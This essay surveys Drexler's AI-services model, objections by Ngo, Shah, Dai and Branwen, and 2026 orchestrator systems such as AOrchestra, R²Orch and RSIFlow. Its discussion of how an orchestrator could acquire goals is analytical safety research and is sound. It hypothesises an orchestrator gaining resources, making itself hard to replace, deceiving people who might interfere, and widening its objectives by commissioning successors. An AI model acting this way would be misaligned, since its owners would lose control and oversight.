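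People could also create dangerous agents on purpose. A collection of services that can build anything can build a self-modifying agent, and Drexler considered it likely that someone would do so unless others actively prevented it. He considered highly adaptive systems with open-ended aims, such as making as much money as possible, especially difficult. To deal with accidental agents, he called for research on how to design stable systems and on which combinations of services start to behave like agents. He also thought people could guide and monitor fast-moving research from outside the development loop. He did not say how much coupling is too much, so an engineer could not use his warning to approve or reject a particular design.

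### What large language models changed

The Future of Humanity Institute released the 2019 report a month before OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* (2023), Drexler compared the report's claims with what had happened since. He concluded that the general model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from anything he had anticipated.

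His best evidence came from AI development itself, where developers were using language models to generate training data for language models and replacing some human feedback during training with AI feedback. In both cases, AI helped improve AI within a process that people organised, much as he had described. The strongly recursive version, in which basic research is largely automated, had "not (yet) occurred". Automation has since gone further, and Anthropic describes coding agents in 2025–2026 that could write and edit entire files on their own.

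Drexler's expectations about specialisation were less accurate. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. In his reassessment, he argues that general models make specialisation easier, because developers can fine-tune or prompt one model to fill many roles, and that the specialised versions are often cheaper and more reliable.

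That reply works for the quality of the services, but it leaves a problem with keeping them separate. The translator, planner, tester and orchestrator in the translation business could now all be the same model with different prompts. They would still have separate roles, and the owners could give them different information and permissions. But if the orchestrator orders an update to the shared weights to improve legal translation, the update also changes the planner, the tester and the orchestrator itself. Drexler suggests keeping models diverse through different training and prompts, but different prompts alone would not prevent this, because the services would still share weights.

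Language models also weakened one of his main arguments against AGI agents. In 2019 he had argued that packing every ability into one autonomous system would be harder than combining separate services and would bring little benefit. Language models showed how one system could have very broad abilities, and he conceded that this undercut the argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He wrote that general agents might be more directly accessible than people had thought, and that their development seemed likely even though services had made them less valuable. He also found the new evidence on agent-like behaviour "far from reassuring", because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can also imitate a power-seeking agent, whether or not doing so would be rational.

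These concessions weaken the 2019 report's forecast but not its advice. The report had presented services both as the direction AI was taking and as a safer way to develop it, and Drexler considered it fortunate that the two agreed, since developers would find the advice easy to follow. In 2023 he still gave the same advice and said he knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents would be more valuable or safer. But even in 2019 he had thought people would probably build general agents anyway, and language models now seemed to offer a more direct route to them, so developers who want the benefits of separation will have to choose it deliberately.

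The reassessment ends by predicting something close to an orchestrator. Drexler expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want, coordinate other models, and become "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents". He thought they would be easier to direct and monitor than a unitary agent, and that their diffuse, bounded goals would make failures milder. This is plausible for a coordinator that assembles existing services for one client at a time. It is less plausible for one that can also commission its own replacement, because the replacement's specification could widen the goals that were supposed to keep failures mild.

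## The overseer objection: arguments that the coordinator becomes an agent

Drexler's case for AI services relies on each service having a limited task, but the task of the system that coordinates them may not be limited. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several months of conversations with Drexler. He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that the collection would be as harmless as its parts, because something would have to combine them.

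### From bounded modules to an overseer with goals

Ngo imagined an *overseer*, an orchestrator trained to perform arbitrary tasks by combining other services, which he called modules.

1. For most complex tasks, some combination of the available modules performs well.
2. Finding that combination for a new task is difficult and takes a broad understanding of the world.
3. The overseer must also carry out and monitor complex plans, so its training probably needs arbitrarily long episodes. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up rewards.
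4. Modules are short-sighted because their training rewards only performance within a short episode. That reason does not carry over to the overseer.
5. If the overseer has goals, it can use the modules to pursue them.

A legal translator trained on one contract at a time is rewarded only for the draft it delivers, while an orchestrator trained on a year's results can be rewarded for actions it took months earlier. Those actions might include building up its budget or making itself hard to replace, and training can reinforce such habits even if nobody intended them.

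Long episodes remove only one reason for thinking that the overseer won't have goals of its own, so the argument doesn't show that it will. Ngo also described how people might supply the goal themselves. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI system's advice or another's work, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

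Ngo asked Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, whether a service with a bounded task would seize extra resources if they helped with the task. Shah said it would, but explained that the hope is that no service can seize a lot of resources and use them productively before its time runs out. That is plausible for a translator with ten minutes to finish a contract, but less plausible for an orchestrator with a year.

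### Powerful services or weak ones

Ngo summarized his objections as a dilemma between powerful services, which are hard to make safe one by one, and weak services, which are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Suppose the owners of the translation business worry about their planner and replace it with five narrow ones, for staffing, pricing, training data and so on. Each is easier to check than the original. But their recommendations will conflict, and the overseer that reconciles them will need much of the judgement that worried the owners in the first place.

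Nate Soares wrote in 2022 that he expected dividing AI into services would either leave out what matters most about intelligence or put enough general intelligence into one service to recreate the whole problem of controlling an AGI. He offered this as a sketch of his views, not a full argument, and warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler.

Drexler in effect offered an answer in *The Open Agency Model* (2023). He proposed that some models generate competing plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan within a budget and a schedule, while people guide the process. He stressed that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a very capable model could fill any of these roles. If so, the services need not be weak. Safety then depends on keeping powerful models within their roles, and a model that proposes plans must not be able to control which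 plan is chosen.

A commenter on Drexler's proposal pointed out that choosing between plans gives people less control than it might seem. Picking one of N plans conveys at most log₂ N bits of information about what the chooser wants, so an owner who picks one of three plans supplies at most about 1.6 bits. Even a choice among four billion plans conveys only about 32 bits, or four bytes, whereas a plan for an advanced task contains thousands of bytes. The planner supplies the rest. The commenter preferred repeated feedback to a single choice because it conveys more information. One bit can still matter a lot if it stops a dangerous plan, but the owner has to recognise the danger.

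Another commenter objected that dividing a system into parts doesn't make its goals easy to change. Corporations and ant colonies have many parts, and both can be very hard to redirect.

### Building the overseer out of services

Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services, and Shah said he would make the same reply. Ngo and Shah agreed that the dispute then depends on how well complex tasks decompose into separate parts.

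Ngo thought many complex tasks decompose badly, and gave the essay he was writing as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how a service that understood the ideas would divide the work with a service that wrote essays. He accepted that an AGI might have modules, but objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others. He expected systems that learned their own internal organisation to outperform ones designed this way, as they already had on simpler tasks.

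Shah gave an example of a decomposition that might work, in which one service thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and another reads the plan and carries out the next step. Each service is bounded, but together they can run a project that lasts for years. Shah at first said that the pair would have no dangerous subgoals, such as gaining resources or deceiving people who might interfere. Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, asked why a planner that thinks for only an hour couldn't include those subgoals in a plan to cure cancer.

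Shah conceded that the dangerous subgoals could be in the plan even if the planner had no lasting goals. He still thought this would be easier to deal with, because people can inspect a plan before anyone acts on it, but he admitted he couldn't fully explain his intuition.

Dai's objection is especially relevant to an orchestrator that can commission components. A planner limited to an hour can order a new planner that may stay in service for years, because the limit applies to how long the first planner runs and not to the effects of what it orders.

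There is some experimental evidence that coordination can be divided among agents. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a system with no central orchestrator. In a crafting game, agents called Logger, Miner and Smith each submit a bid at every decision, and the highest bidder acts. The Smith, for example, won with a bid of 0.8 and built a crafting table. The agents learned both how to act and how to bid, and they outperformed a single model trained for the same work. The paper also reports gains in robot navigation and online research.

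This supports Shah's position on competitiveness, at least for tasks of this kind, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The agents still learn from rewards for progress on the overall task, and the bids help determine which agents get credit. Training therefore shapes the group towards a common objective even though no agent is in charge.

### Do agents pursue self-improvement harder?

Ngo predicted that unified agents would eventually overtake systems of services, partly because agents would "be optimising harder for self-improvement". When Shah asked why, Ngo replied that an agent with long-term goals has its own reasons to become more capable, while services improve only as far as people tell them to, and people are cautious and slow.

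Shah agreed that this would make agents improve faster, but he didn't expect a large effect, because people aren't cautious or slow about AI development when they are confident it isn't dangerous, and they might feel the same about improving the basic building blocks of services. Ngo also thought that a collection of tightly constrained modules was unlikely to be the best architecture for self-improvement, even if it was faster to build at first. Shah saw no strong argument either way.

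Authority to commission improvements makes a service more like an agent. Ngo's contrast works best when people have to request each improvement. With one standing instruction to reduce errors, the translation orchestrator can keep ordering improvements as fast as its suppliers can deliver them, until its budget runs out. If its instructions set a target error rate, it may still stop sooner than an agent with open-ended goals, because its task is complete once it reaches the target.

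### Why systems that choose their own data do better

Ngo's argument concerns what an overseer might do with its power. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer and independent researcher Gwern Branwen, explains why people would grant it so much. A *tool AI* only calculates and reports, leaving people to decide what to do with the answer, while an *agent AI* takes actions itself. Branwen thinks people will keep choosing agents because agents will outperform tools. Despite the title, the argument doesn't depend on tools having desires.

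Part of the reason is commercial, since people would rather have a system do a task than advise them on how to do it. Branwen also argues that agents learn better, because learning involves many decisions and a system that makes those decisions well gets more out of the same data and computing power.

Choosing data is the clearest case. Suppose the legal translator handles short contracts well but loses track of clauses in contracts above a certain length, and the orchestrator needs to find that cutoff. Locating it to within a thousandth of the range takes roughly 1,000 tests if the lengths are random, but only about ten if the orchestrator chooses each length to halve the remaining range. Branwen notes that, in general, careful choice can reduce the number of examples needed for an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). That result comes from a simplified problem, and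 real gains are usually smaller.

Branwen extends the argument to training settings, network architectures and experiments in the outside world. For example, the Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting moves from human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that were not in the human data.

A short general proof also shows that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except report. Branwen adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. The proof compares the best possible systems, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular agent will outperform a particular tool. Language models have also acquired much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, without choosing what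 to read or acting on the world.

Even so, the argument applies strongly to an orchestrator that orders components. The translation orchestrator has data on which contracts customers dispute, so it could ask a lawyer to correct only the most informative ones. It could also pay for small training runs before a large one, and test whether a smaller model would be good enough. A competitor whose orchestrator had to pick from a fixed catalogue would probably fall behind. But the advantage isn't automatic. When Zhang and colleagues let their hyperagents edit the rule for choosing parents, the results were no better than with the researchers' own rule.

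### Delegating the design without the objective

Branwen's most ambitious example comes close to an orchestrator with full commissioning authority. A user uploads a data set and a *loss function*, a formula that assigns a cost, here in money, to each kind of error. A top-level neural network then designs other networks, trying different architectures and settings to best balance the cost of errors against the cost of computing. It applies what it learned from thousands of earlier customers' tasks. The user sends in new data, and the best network so far processes it.

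The top-level network makes all the design decisions, but the user still sets the objective. Branwen's argument about performance gives no reason to change this, because one system can outperform another only by some standard. If an orchestrator replaced the goal of faithful translation with the goal of fewer disputes, that change would not make it better at what its owners wanted.

However, design decisions include many smaller objectives. The orchestrator set the legal translator's objective when it wrote the translator's specification and decided what counted as a serious error. Branwen lists changing the loss function among the actions that can improve a system. Owners who specify only "profit" have kept the overall objective but delegated every decision about what a good translation is.

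Branwen's commercial argument also gives owners a reason to set broader objectives. Branwen argues that most narrow objectives are substitutes for what people really want. An investor, for example, would rather have money than excellent predictions about stocks. YouTube moved from predicting which video a user would watch next to reinforcement learning, which accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. Branwen quotes the lead author of that work, who called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said the system could "lead the users toward a different state". Engineers still chose the objective, but it now rewarded influence over users. Such objectives reintroduce the long horizons that worried Ngo.

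People might also hand over more authority because a system recommends it. Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool AI that must find the best plan using its controller's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else available, so the best plan may be to let it act. Likewise, an orchestrator asked how to improve the translation business might correctly recommend that it get a larger budget and need fewer approvals. The owners could accept a series of such recommendations, each sensible by itself, and end up with little control.

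Branwen's argument supports delegating design choices and explains why owners might give an orchestrator broad objectives, but it doesn't support letting the orchestrator set its own.

### The 2019 premises and the general models of 2026

Ngo's prediction that combining services in one system would be more efficient if many of them needed similar abilities has held up best. Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) uses invented figures to show why. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, ten tasks cost about $1.01 trillion. Like Drexler, Barnett still expected cheaper specialised versions to survive. He expected translation, for example, to need a much smaller model than a chief executive's work.

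It is less clear whether general models amount to one agent. In the comments below the article, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that copies of GPT-4 were closer to a single agent than Drexler's readers would have expected, because they had the same memories and largely the same values. Barnett replied that the copies were not coordinating to pursue long-term goals, and that GPT-4 was still a bounded service.

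Developers have since trained overseers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose trained orchestrator creates up to 100 sub-agents and coordinates up to 1,500 steps. Its successor, K2.6, handles up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) reports that a model trained to direct other models beat the best competing system on every task tested. Ngo was right that developers would train a system to do the combining, but these successes suggest that many complex tasks can be split into subtasks more successfully than he expected.

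In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler now argues that an overseer needs good judgement about what to ask rather than encyclopaedic knowledge, so developers could limit what it learns and give it selective access to outside expertise. But this would not necessarily limit its power, and he warns in the same essay that a specialised orchestrator "could direct enormous AI resources while in itself having minimal capabilities".

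The premise about long episodes is only partly borne out. Thousands of steps is a long episode by 2019 standards, but it is far from the arbitrarily long episodes that Ngo had in mind. The published training objectives are also tied to particular tasks. Kimi K2.5's orchestrator learned from the reward

r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

where the terms reward task performance, parallel work and finishing, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of the last two. *E³-Orch* (2026) describes another orchestrator, trained to perform well and produce complete, workable plans at low cost while the components it directs stay frozen. Designers chose both objectives, and neither directly rewards gaining resources or staying in operation. The cost penalty in E³-Orch even discourages using more resources than a task needs. These results don't show that a trained overseer develops goals of its own, although the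 experiments were not designed to find out.

Ngo predicted that systems with interfaces people can understand would be uncompetitive. This has not come true so far, since the Conductor directs other models in ordinary language. But Drexler expects models to stop communicating in text and exchange their internal numerical representations directly. If they do, people may no longer be able to read the plans Shah was counting on them to inspect.

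## Orchestrators that create sub-agents on demand: AOrchestra and R²Orch

An orchestrator can create a new component without training a model, by giving an existing one new instructions and tools. Many systems from 2026 create such components, which are usually called *sub-agents*. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests language models as orchestrators, defines an "agent swarm" partly by the orchestrator's ability to create sub-agents during a task and give them different roles, models, tools and contexts.

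### The four fields of a sub-agent

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, define a sub-agent by filling in four fields:

- *Instruction*: what to do, and what counts as success.
- *Context*: the findings from earlier work that the sub-agent needs.
- *Tools*: the actions it can take, such as searching the web or running code.
- *Model*: the language model that runs it.

The orchestrator can only delegate, by filling in the fields and starting the sub-agent they describe, or finish, by submitting an answer. It can't search, run code or edit files itself. Each sub-agent reports its results and any errors, and the orchestrator then delegates again or finishes. In the experiments, the orchestrator had at most ten turns per task, and each sub-agent had at most 50 steps.

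Other designs use slightly different fields. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator specifies a subgoal, context, tools and an execution budget that limits each sub-agent's work.

### One task from start to finish

One question in GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, is how many of the "twelve animals of the Chinese zodiac" in a 2015 Metropolitan Museum of Art exhibition have a visible hand. The exhibition was named after that year's zodiac animal. The orchestrator and the sub-agents both used Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

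The orchestrator began by guessing the catalogue numbers, and the first sub-agent found that they belonged to unrelated drawings. The second instruction warned against those numbers and suggested another set, which was correct. It covered twelve jade figures, but one sub-agent after another failed to finish the count. The fifth ran out of time after discovering that the snake's hands are inside its sleeves, and the orchestrator included this in the context for the sixth. A description then turned up in which each of the other eleven animals holds an object. The orchestrator used three more sub-agents to check for other hidden hands, and gave the correct answer, 11, on its last turn. The task cost $3.06, about four times the average for GAIA.

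All nine sub-agents used the same model, and the orchestrator never used the tools field to restrict what they could do. The sub-agents differed only in their instructions and context.

Selecting the context for sub-agents seems to help, though. On a sample of 50 GAIA questions, AOrchestra answered 96% correctly when the orchestrator selected the context, 86% when sub-agents got no context, and 84% when they got the orchestrator's whole history. These gaps amount to five or six questions.

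Each sub-agent lasts for one subtask, which puts it at the short end of Gong and colleagues' scale of persistence. AOrchestra starts the next question with the same orchestrator and no saved specialists. Creating sub-agents lets AOrchestra adapt to a task, but it doesn't improve from one task to the next unless someone trains it.

### What AOrchestra's percentages measure

The main comparison used the benchmarks GAIA, Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software). Every system ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the scores are success rates on the first try.

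| Benchmark | Tasks used | AOrchestra | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | 80.0% | 66.1% (OpenHands) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 70 | 52.9% | 34.3% (mini-SWE-agent) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 100 | 82.0% | 64.0% (ReAct) |

OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are existing agent frameworks, and ReAct is a simple loop in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting.

The AOrchestra paper reports a gain of 16.28%, described as a relative improvement over the strongest baseline in the abstract and as percentage points in the conclusion. Neither description matches the scores. AOrchestra averaged 71.6% and the best single baseline averaged 49.5%, a gain of 22.1 points, or a relative gain of 45%. Measured against the best baseline on each benchmark, the average gain is 16.8 points.

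The gain is large by any of these measures, but it depends on the model. With Gemini still running the orchestrator but DeepSeek-V3.2 running the sub-agents, AOrchestra's average lead shrank to 3.7 points. In that setup, mini-SWE-agent beat it on SWE-Bench by 84% to 76%. AOrchestra also costs more than a single agent. With Gemini, it cost $0.79 per GAIA question, compared with $0.07 for ReAct, which got 49% right.

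Ruan and colleagues also replaced Gemini as the orchestrator with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and fine-tuned it on about 2,000 examples of orchestration by Gemini. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on GAIA from 56.97% to 68.48% (the reported 11.51% gain is in percentage points). Part of what the orchestrator learned may have been to keep trying, since it made 56% more attempts after training. Those extra attempts are part of the reason the cost per question nearly doubled, from $0.36 to $0.68.

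The reported 18.5% saving is in dollars per question and required no training. The orchestrator could now choose among several models for its sub-agents, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds to balance accuracy against cost. Average cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57, while accuracy rose from 72.12% to 75.15%, or five more correct answers. Using Gemini for everything was still more accurate, at 80%.

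### Building a team one edit at a time

According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, training only the orchestrator is the cheapest approach and the most common in practice. *E³-Orch* and *DynaFlow* (2026) both do this, with *DynaFlow* using successful examples from a teacher model. *R²Orch* (2026) also automates the choice of what to train the orchestrator on.

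Its orchestrator, the *Director*, designs a team for each task as an *agent graph*. Each node is an agent with a role prompt and a model, and each link is a hand-off between two agents. The Director starts with an empty graph and has eight possible edits: add an agent, write its prompt, set its model, assign it to a layer, consider a link between two agents, delete an agent, choose which agent gives the final answer, or finish. For a mathematics problem, it might add a solver and a checker, link them, and make the checker's answer final.

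A program checks each edit before applying it and returns feedback to the Director. When the Director finishes, existing models called *Workers* run the graph. A *verifier* then scores the answer 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The Director's reward is this score minus a small penalty for the computation the Workers use.

### Practice tasks and disappearing skills

The Director makes five attempts at each training task. Training reinforces the choices behind better-than-average attempts and discourages the rest. If all five succeed or all five fail, there is almost nothing to learn from, so a second model, the *Proposer*, learns to pick tasks of middling difficulty. Its reward is based on

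4p(1 − p)

where p is the Director's estimated chance of solving the task. The formula gives 1 for a task that the Director solves half the time, 0.36 for one it solves 90% of the time, and 0 for one it always or never solves. At 50%, all five attempts have the same result only about 6% of the time. At 90%, they do so 59% of the time.

The Proposer picks two tasks at a time from lists of eight benchmark tasks. The paper calls this self-play, although the Proposer doesn't invent tasks or play against the Director.

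The Director also starts with *skills*, written guidance that the researchers prepared by hand for each benchmark. The aim is for the Director to learn this guidance and then work without it. In each group of five attempts, two include a particular skill and three leave it out. If both attempts with the skill succeed and one of the three without it does, the skill's estimated benefit is 1 − 1/3, or 67 percentage points. An estimate from one group is too noisy, so the system waits for at least twelve groups. It withdraws the skill if the expected loss is no more than two points.

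A language model writes new skills based on tasks that the Director failed both with and without the skill under test. The system also retests skills it has withdrawn, and it reversed one of 12 withdrawals.

The paper describes the system as recursive because these changes feed back into training. The Proposer normally estimates difficulty from attempts that leave a skill out, so as skills disappear, it chooses tasks that the Director is still learning to do unaided.

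### Better results from the same Workers

The Director, the Proposer and the Workers all started as the same model, Qwen3.5-9B. Training added a small set of weights to the Director and left the Workers unchanged, which avoids the side effects of updating shared weights. The whole run took about 106 GPU-hours.

The Director, tested without skills, had the best score on all twelve benchmarks, including six that had supplied no training tasks. The table shows three of them: AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), SWE-Bench and WebShop (simulated online shopping). PATS, another training method that gradually withdraws skills, came second on all three.

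| Version | AIME 2026 | SWE-Bench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 48.7% | 15.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on the tasks | 34.0% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
| PATS | 74.0% | 40.2% | 88.0% |
| Director with basic reinforcement learning | 59.3% | 35.0% | 71.7% |
| R²Orch with tasks chosen at random | 66.7% | 38.9% | 87.0% |
| Full R²Orch | 81.3% | 42.8% | 91.1% |

Training a Director to organise copies of the untrained model achieved far more than training the model to do the tasks itself, which helped little and made it worse at mathematics. On SWE-Bench, the Director with basic reinforcement learning accounts for 19 of the 27 points gained over the model alone, and the Proposer and skills add the other 8. The lead over PATS is 2.7 points, or about three problems out of 128.

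The last two rows used the same number of training attempts, so comparing them shows what the Proposer contributed. It learned to choose practice tasks that produced a better Director than randomly chosen tasks did. This comes closer to Duan and colleagues' test for effective recursion than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, because the training budgets match. But the Proposer only selects the tasks, and researchers wrote the training procedure that uses them.

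The Director also improved other Workers without further training. The researchers replaced Qwen with six other models, one at a time, and the Director raised each model's scores on every benchmark. On the six benchmarks that had supplied training tasks, the gap between the strongest and weakest Workers fell from 25.7 points to 6.4.

Drexler had stressed that a developer can stay the same while its products improve. R²Orch does the reverse, improving the orchestrator while leaving the components it directs unchanged. Owners who re-examined only the components after each round of training would find no change, even as the whole system became much more capable.

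However, Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026) found in *MAS-Orchestra* that the benefit of a larger team depends on the structure of the task and the ability of the models, and is often small in competition mathematics. R²Orch's biggest lead over its rivals was on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that test has only 30 problems. Users of MAS-Orchestra can limit the orchestrator to a single sub-agent.

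### Meta-Agent writes its own checks

R²Orch's Director does not control the verifier. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) gives its system more control over how its agents are judged. Its planner designs a team of agents from a task description and writes the criteria that each agent's work must meet. A language model checks the agents against these criteria before they start, and checks their outputs as they work. If the plan itself seems to be at fault, the system redesigns the affected part of the team.

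In one example, Meta-Agent built a team to complete Python functions. One agent analysed the specification, another planned the algorithm, a third wrote the code and a fourth checked it. Meta-Agent rejected its first version of the analyst for passing on raw text instead of the required fields. It also did part of the work of commissioning by searching the web for outside services that the team could use, and it recommended language models from OpenAI and Anthropic for writing the code.

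The checks seem useful. On DROP, a reading test, removing verification during construction lowered the score from 82.7% to 75.6%. Across six benchmarks, Meta-Agent averaged 82.7%, compared with 80.3% for AFlow, an earlier system that searches for good workflows, although this was a single run. But a planner that misinterprets a task can repeat the mistake in its criteria, and then a wrong answer passes every check. In these experiments, only the benchmarks' answers and hidden tests could expose such a mistake. A business using Meta-Agent would have to supply its own outside test.

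### What the orchestrators cannot do

None of these three orchestrators can train a model. AOrchestra's two actions and R²Orch's eight edits include no way to start a training run, and Meta-Agent's pipeline has no training step. R²Orch's training program updates the Director automatically, but the Director can't request an update or extend one to the Workers. (RSIFlow, another system from 2026, does retrain a component.)

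These systems can't change the final test either. AOrchestra's orchestrator decides when to submit an answer, but the benchmark determines whether it is right. In R²Orch, no edit affects the verifier, the Proposer or the rules for withdrawing skills. Meta-Agent can write and revise its internal criteria, but not the benchmark's tests.

AOrchestra limits how far its orchestrator can enlarge its own powers. The orchestrator chooses models and tools from fixed lists and can't give itself more turns. It also can't create another orchestrator, because the list of tools for sub-agents doesn't include delegation. But on Terminal-Bench its sub-agents can run shell commands and install software, so one of them could write a program that works as a new tool. The isolated container around each sub-agent therefore limits what it can actually do, while the tool list limits only what the orchestrator can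 assign. Each sub-agent gets a fresh container, so the program would not reach the next one. *R²Orch* also recommends running its system in an isolated environment.

The researchers chose most of these limits, and a developer could remove some of them with a small change. If AOrchestra's list of tools included "fine-tune this model", the orchestrator could order retrained components by filling in the same four fields.

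## RSIFlow: a meta-agent that retrains its task agent and revises its own methods

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, built RSIFlow, in which an orchestrator can have a component retrained. The component, called the *Task-Agent*, writes code, calls software tools and answers questions that take several searches. The orchestrator, called the *Meta-Agent*, improves the Task-Agent and revises its own methods as it learns which improvements work. It is a small-scale orchestrator because it directs one component and three development procedures instead of a whole team.

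### One round

The Task-Agent runs on a small open model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, while the Meta-Agent runs on OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Every round follows the same steps.

1. *Run.* The current Task-Agent attempts 600 training tasks, 200 of each kind. The system records what it did, the feedback it got and its score.
2. *Choose.* The Meta-Agent reads these records, looks up lessons from earlier rounds and picks one part of the Task-Agent to change: its model, its harness or its *artifacts*, meaning the programs and answers it has produced. It also writes down what effect it expects and what must not get worse.
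3. *Build.* The Meta-Agent runs the procedure for that part, which produces a candidate.
4. *Test.* The system scores the candidate on the same 600 tasks.
5. *Keep or reject.* If the candidate works and scores higher by any margin, it becomes the new Task-Agent. If not, the Meta-Agent gets a second attempt, starting again from the unchanged Task-Agent. If that fails too, the old Task-Agent stays.
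6. *Learn.* The Meta-Agent draws lessons from all its attempts, including the failures, and updates its own harness.

To change the model, the Meta-Agent collects the Task-Agent's successful attempts, and a training program uses them to fine-tune a small set of added weights. The rules exclude answers that the Meta-Agent helped repair, so the Task-Agent learns only from its own successes. To change the harness, the Meta-Agent looks for a fault that recurs across tasks and writes new code to prevent it.

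Changing artifacts is a more limited intervention. The Meta-Agent points out what is wrong with an answer, and the Task-Agent revises it. The revised answer doesn't help with other tasks, but the Meta-Agent keeps what it learned about giving feedback.

### The pair that enters the next round

Zhang and colleagues write the state of the system at round t as

Xₜ = (Tₜ, Mₜ), with Tₜ = (θₜ, Hₜ^Task, Aₜ^Task) and Mₜ = (φ, Hₜ^Meta)

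T is the Task-Agent, made up of its model weights θ, its harness H^Task and its artifacts A^Task. M is the Meta-Agent, made up of its model weights φ and its harness H^Meta. The symbol φ has no subscript t because those weights never change. If J(T; Bₜ) is the score of a Task-Agent T on the batch of training tasks Bₜ, a candidate T′ becomes Tₜ₊₁ only if

J(T′; Bₜ) > J(Tₜ; Bₜ)

The Meta-Agent's own update is

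Hₜ₊₁^Meta = (Actionₜ₊₁, Kₜ₊₁, Planningₜ)

K is its library of lessons, and Action covers the instructions and code for looking up and applying them. Planning, which breaks an objective into steps, carries over unchanged. The new pair (Tₜ₊₁, Mₜ₊₁) then starts the next round.

Each lesson in the library records when it applies, which part of the Task-Agent to change, how to change it, what to preserve, what result to expect, and the evidence for and against the lesson. The Meta-Agent can add lessons, attach new evidence to old ones, revise them or merge them. Its instructions require it to count each intervention as one piece of evidence, even if several later entries refer to that intervention.

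In one run, the Task-Agent kept submitting prose or program output when a task called for source code. The Meta-Agent added a check for complete programs and saved the method as a lesson. In the next round, it applied the same idea to tool use, and the harness required a receipt showing that an operation had succeeded before accepting the Task-Agent's claim to have finished.

A new Task-Agent has to beat the old one on 600 tasks, but the Meta-Agent's changes to itself take effect without a comparable test. If the Meta-Agent draws a wrong lesson, the first sign may be a worse candidate Task-Agent in a later round. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the stability of these updates needs more study.

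### What the researchers fixed in advance

| | Fixed by the researchers | Left to the Meta-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Higher scores on three kinds of task | Nothing |
| Data | 3,000 tasks in five set batches | Which successful attempts to train on |
| Evaluator | Scoring programs and the rule for accepting candidates | Nothing |
| Possible changes | Three procedures, with set training parameters | Which procedure to use, and what to change with it |
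| Budget and stopping | Five rounds, two attempts per round and a limit on computation | How to use the two attempts |
| Meta-Agent | Model weights and planning | Its lessons and how it applies them |

The instructions for harness changes also forbid altering the data, altering the evaluator, or writing answers into the code. Within these limits, the procedure does not include a step where a person approves changes. RSIFlow has more commissioning authority than the orchestrators with frozen workers because it can order retraining and install the result, but it cannot change what counts as an improvement.

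### Results on six benchmarks

After training, the researchers froze the system and tested it on 744 new tasks from six benchmarks. The coding and tool-use benchmarks were different from the training collections, so they tested whether the improvements carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The search questions were new but came from the same two collections as the training questions.

The researchers compared RSIFlow with seven other methods. One of them, SIA, can change either the model or the harness but doesn't revise how it chooses between them. The scores are averages over the six benchmarks.

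| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best method that changes only the model | 41.4% | 51.8% |
| Best method that changes only the harness | 43.6% | 54.3% |
| Hyperagents | 41.3% | 53.6% |
| SIA | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| RSIFlow | 51.2% | 60.0% |

RSIFlow had the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations of benchmark and model. Its largest lead was on HumanEval+, a test of writing Python functions, where it scored 68.3% with the smaller model and the next best method scored 54.3%.

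However, a much stronger model helped RSIFlow's small Task-Agent during the test. When RSIFlow uses the artifacts procedure, GPT-5.6 Sol, the Meta-Agent, reads the record of the Task-Agent's attempt and advises it on one revision. The Meta-Agent sees error messages and formatting problems but not the correct answers or the test scores. Before this step, RSIFlow with the smaller model averaged 47.1%, and its lead over SIA was 2 points rather than 6. All the methods had the same computing limits per task, but Zhang and colleagues note that their total training costs could differ.

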